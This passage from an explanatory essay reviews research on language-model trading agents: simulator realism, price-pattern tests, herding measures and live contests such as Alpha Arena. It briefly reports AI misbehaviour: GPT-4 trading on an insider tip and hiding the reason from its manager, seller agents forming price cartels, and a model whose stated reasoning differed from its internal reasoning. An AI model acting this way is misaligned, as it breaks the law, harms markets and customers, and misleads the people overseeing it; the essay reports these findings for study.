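Adding more agents doesn't necessarily make a simulation more realistic. Cao and colleagues increased the number of small investors in two existing simulators from 50 to 500, which took about ten times as much computing. One simulator tracked the real market more closely as it grew, while the other improved at first and then got worse.

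The goals in these experiments are also unusually narrow. Andon Labs asks each model to make as much money as it can, and no regulator is watching. A real firm would have lawyers, and its owners could be taken to court or imprisoned. Ren and colleagues describe an auction in which sellers' agents colluded less under regulatory oversight, but more when an authority figure pressured them. In another experiment they describe, GPT-4, under pressure to perform, traded on an insider tip in most runs and usually hid the reason from its manager. The strongest instruction against illegal trading nearly stopped this. The vending-machine cartels are therefore better evidence of what agents can do than of how often properly supervised agents would do it, although a firm desperate for profit might put its agents under the same pressure.

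Agents can seem more capable than they are when their training data covers the test. Some of the steadiest models in Saxena and colleagues' market had been trained on text about the experiment they were repeating. Tests that replay history have the same flaw. Ren and colleagues cite a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when given company announcements from 2019. In another study they review, trading agents' Sharpe ratios (a measure of return relative to risk) fell by 51–62% when the test covered a period after the models' training data ended. Agents that keep prices close to fundamental value in a test may do worse during events that nobody has written about yet.

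Finally, unlike Karten and colleagues' simulation, most don't remove traders who lose money, so the agents never run out of traders to exploit, such as the trend-followers in Dou and colleagues' market. Removing the losers should limit extraction, but it might not make prices steadier, because it would also remove agents that bet against a bubble too early.

### Matching the pattern of real prices

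Modellers judge how realistic a simulated market is by checking its price movements for two patterns in particular that are found in real markets. The first is that large moves are much more common than a bell curve predicts. If an index's daily returns followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, it would move by 5% or more about once in 6,900 years, yet the Dow fell 22.6% in one day in 1987. The second is that volatility comes in clusters, so after a day with a large move in either direction, another is more likely than usual.

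A simulation can reproduce both patterns for the wrong reason. Suppose that news comes in bursts. Nine days in ten are calm, with a standard deviation of 0.75%, and the tenth is stormy, with a standard deviation of 2.25%. Over all days, the standard deviation is still about 1%:

√(0.9 × 0.75² + 0.1 × 2.25²) ≈ 1.01

But a move of 5% or more now happens about once every 18 months, and if the stormy days occur close together, volatility is also clustered. No trader in this example copied another or sold because the price had fallen.

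Feedback between traders can produce the same patterns. Li and colleagues note that a 1999 model generated both patterns with rule-based traders, some following price charts and others fundamental value. Ren and colleagues report that TwinMarket's language-model agents also produced them. A simulation that doesn't produce these patterns is probably missing something important, but producing them doesn't show that real prices move for the same reasons, or that language models are needed to explain them.

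Cao and colleagues used a harder test, comparing simulated returns with the actual returns of 50 Chinese shares over 117 trading days in 2025. Their own simulator did best, but its returns had a correlation of only 0.264 with the real ones, which means they accounted for about 7% of the variation. A simulator with purely rule-based agents matched the size of real price swings slightly better than two earlier simulators built on language models, but its returns had no useful correlation with the real ones.

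A simulation would be more convincing if it predicted the effect of a change that its designers hadn't used to build it, such as the circuit breaker China introduced in 2016. Research on pricing comes closest. Simulated sellers took a long time to learn to keep prices high, and German petrol stations' margins were also slow to rise after local rivals adopted pricing software. The match is encouraging, but the stations' programs may not have learned in the same way as the simulated sellers.

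### How much real trading do these agents do?

The Bank of England assessed in November 2026 that autonomous agents still had only a limited role in systemically important functions. That month, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that human traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. The traders have an interest in this conclusion, but it agrees with the Bank's assessment.

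Neither source shows how the agents already in use affect prices. Economists have had a way to measure herding since the 1990s, when Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny developed one for investment funds. Applied to agents, it would be:

herding = |share of agents buying this asset − share buying across all assets| − gap expected by chance

Suppose 80 of the 100 agents that trade a certain share today are buying it, while across all shares half of the agents are buying. The gap is 30 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points on average, and subtracting that gives a measure of 26 points. The measure would show whether agents crowd into the same trades, but not whether they do so because they copy one another or because their strategies are correlated.

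Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied this or any similar measure to live trading by agents. An investigator would first need to know which orders came from agents.

Public contests avoid the problem because everyone knows who the traders are. In Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1, six leading language models traded cryptocurrency perpetual futures with real money. These contracts have no expiry date and let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. With each trade, a model had to give its reasons, its confidence and its exit plan. According to Ren and colleagues, most of the models lost money over the short season, and their stated confidence didn't track their results. In one test, a model's visible reasoning also differed from its internal reasoning. Several simulation studies infer an agent's motives from its notes, which may be unreliable for the same reason.

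Six traders in a large market can show whether agents trade alike, but not whether they would collude or cause a crash, because their orders are too small to affect the market much. Ren and colleagues report that in another test, *LiveTradeBench*, models traded in distinct and stable styles, which is some evidence against Hall's fear that they will converge. But Hall expected investors to push agents to converge, and nobody had yet put large sums behind whichever style earned the most.

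Andon Labs has concluded that it should put models to work in the real world. Its experiments include a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, according to AI Engineer. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most real profit. In early December 2026, one business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. Because these agents can harm real customers, their dishonesty is harder to excuse as part of a game. But the businesses sell such different things that they have no common price to fix.
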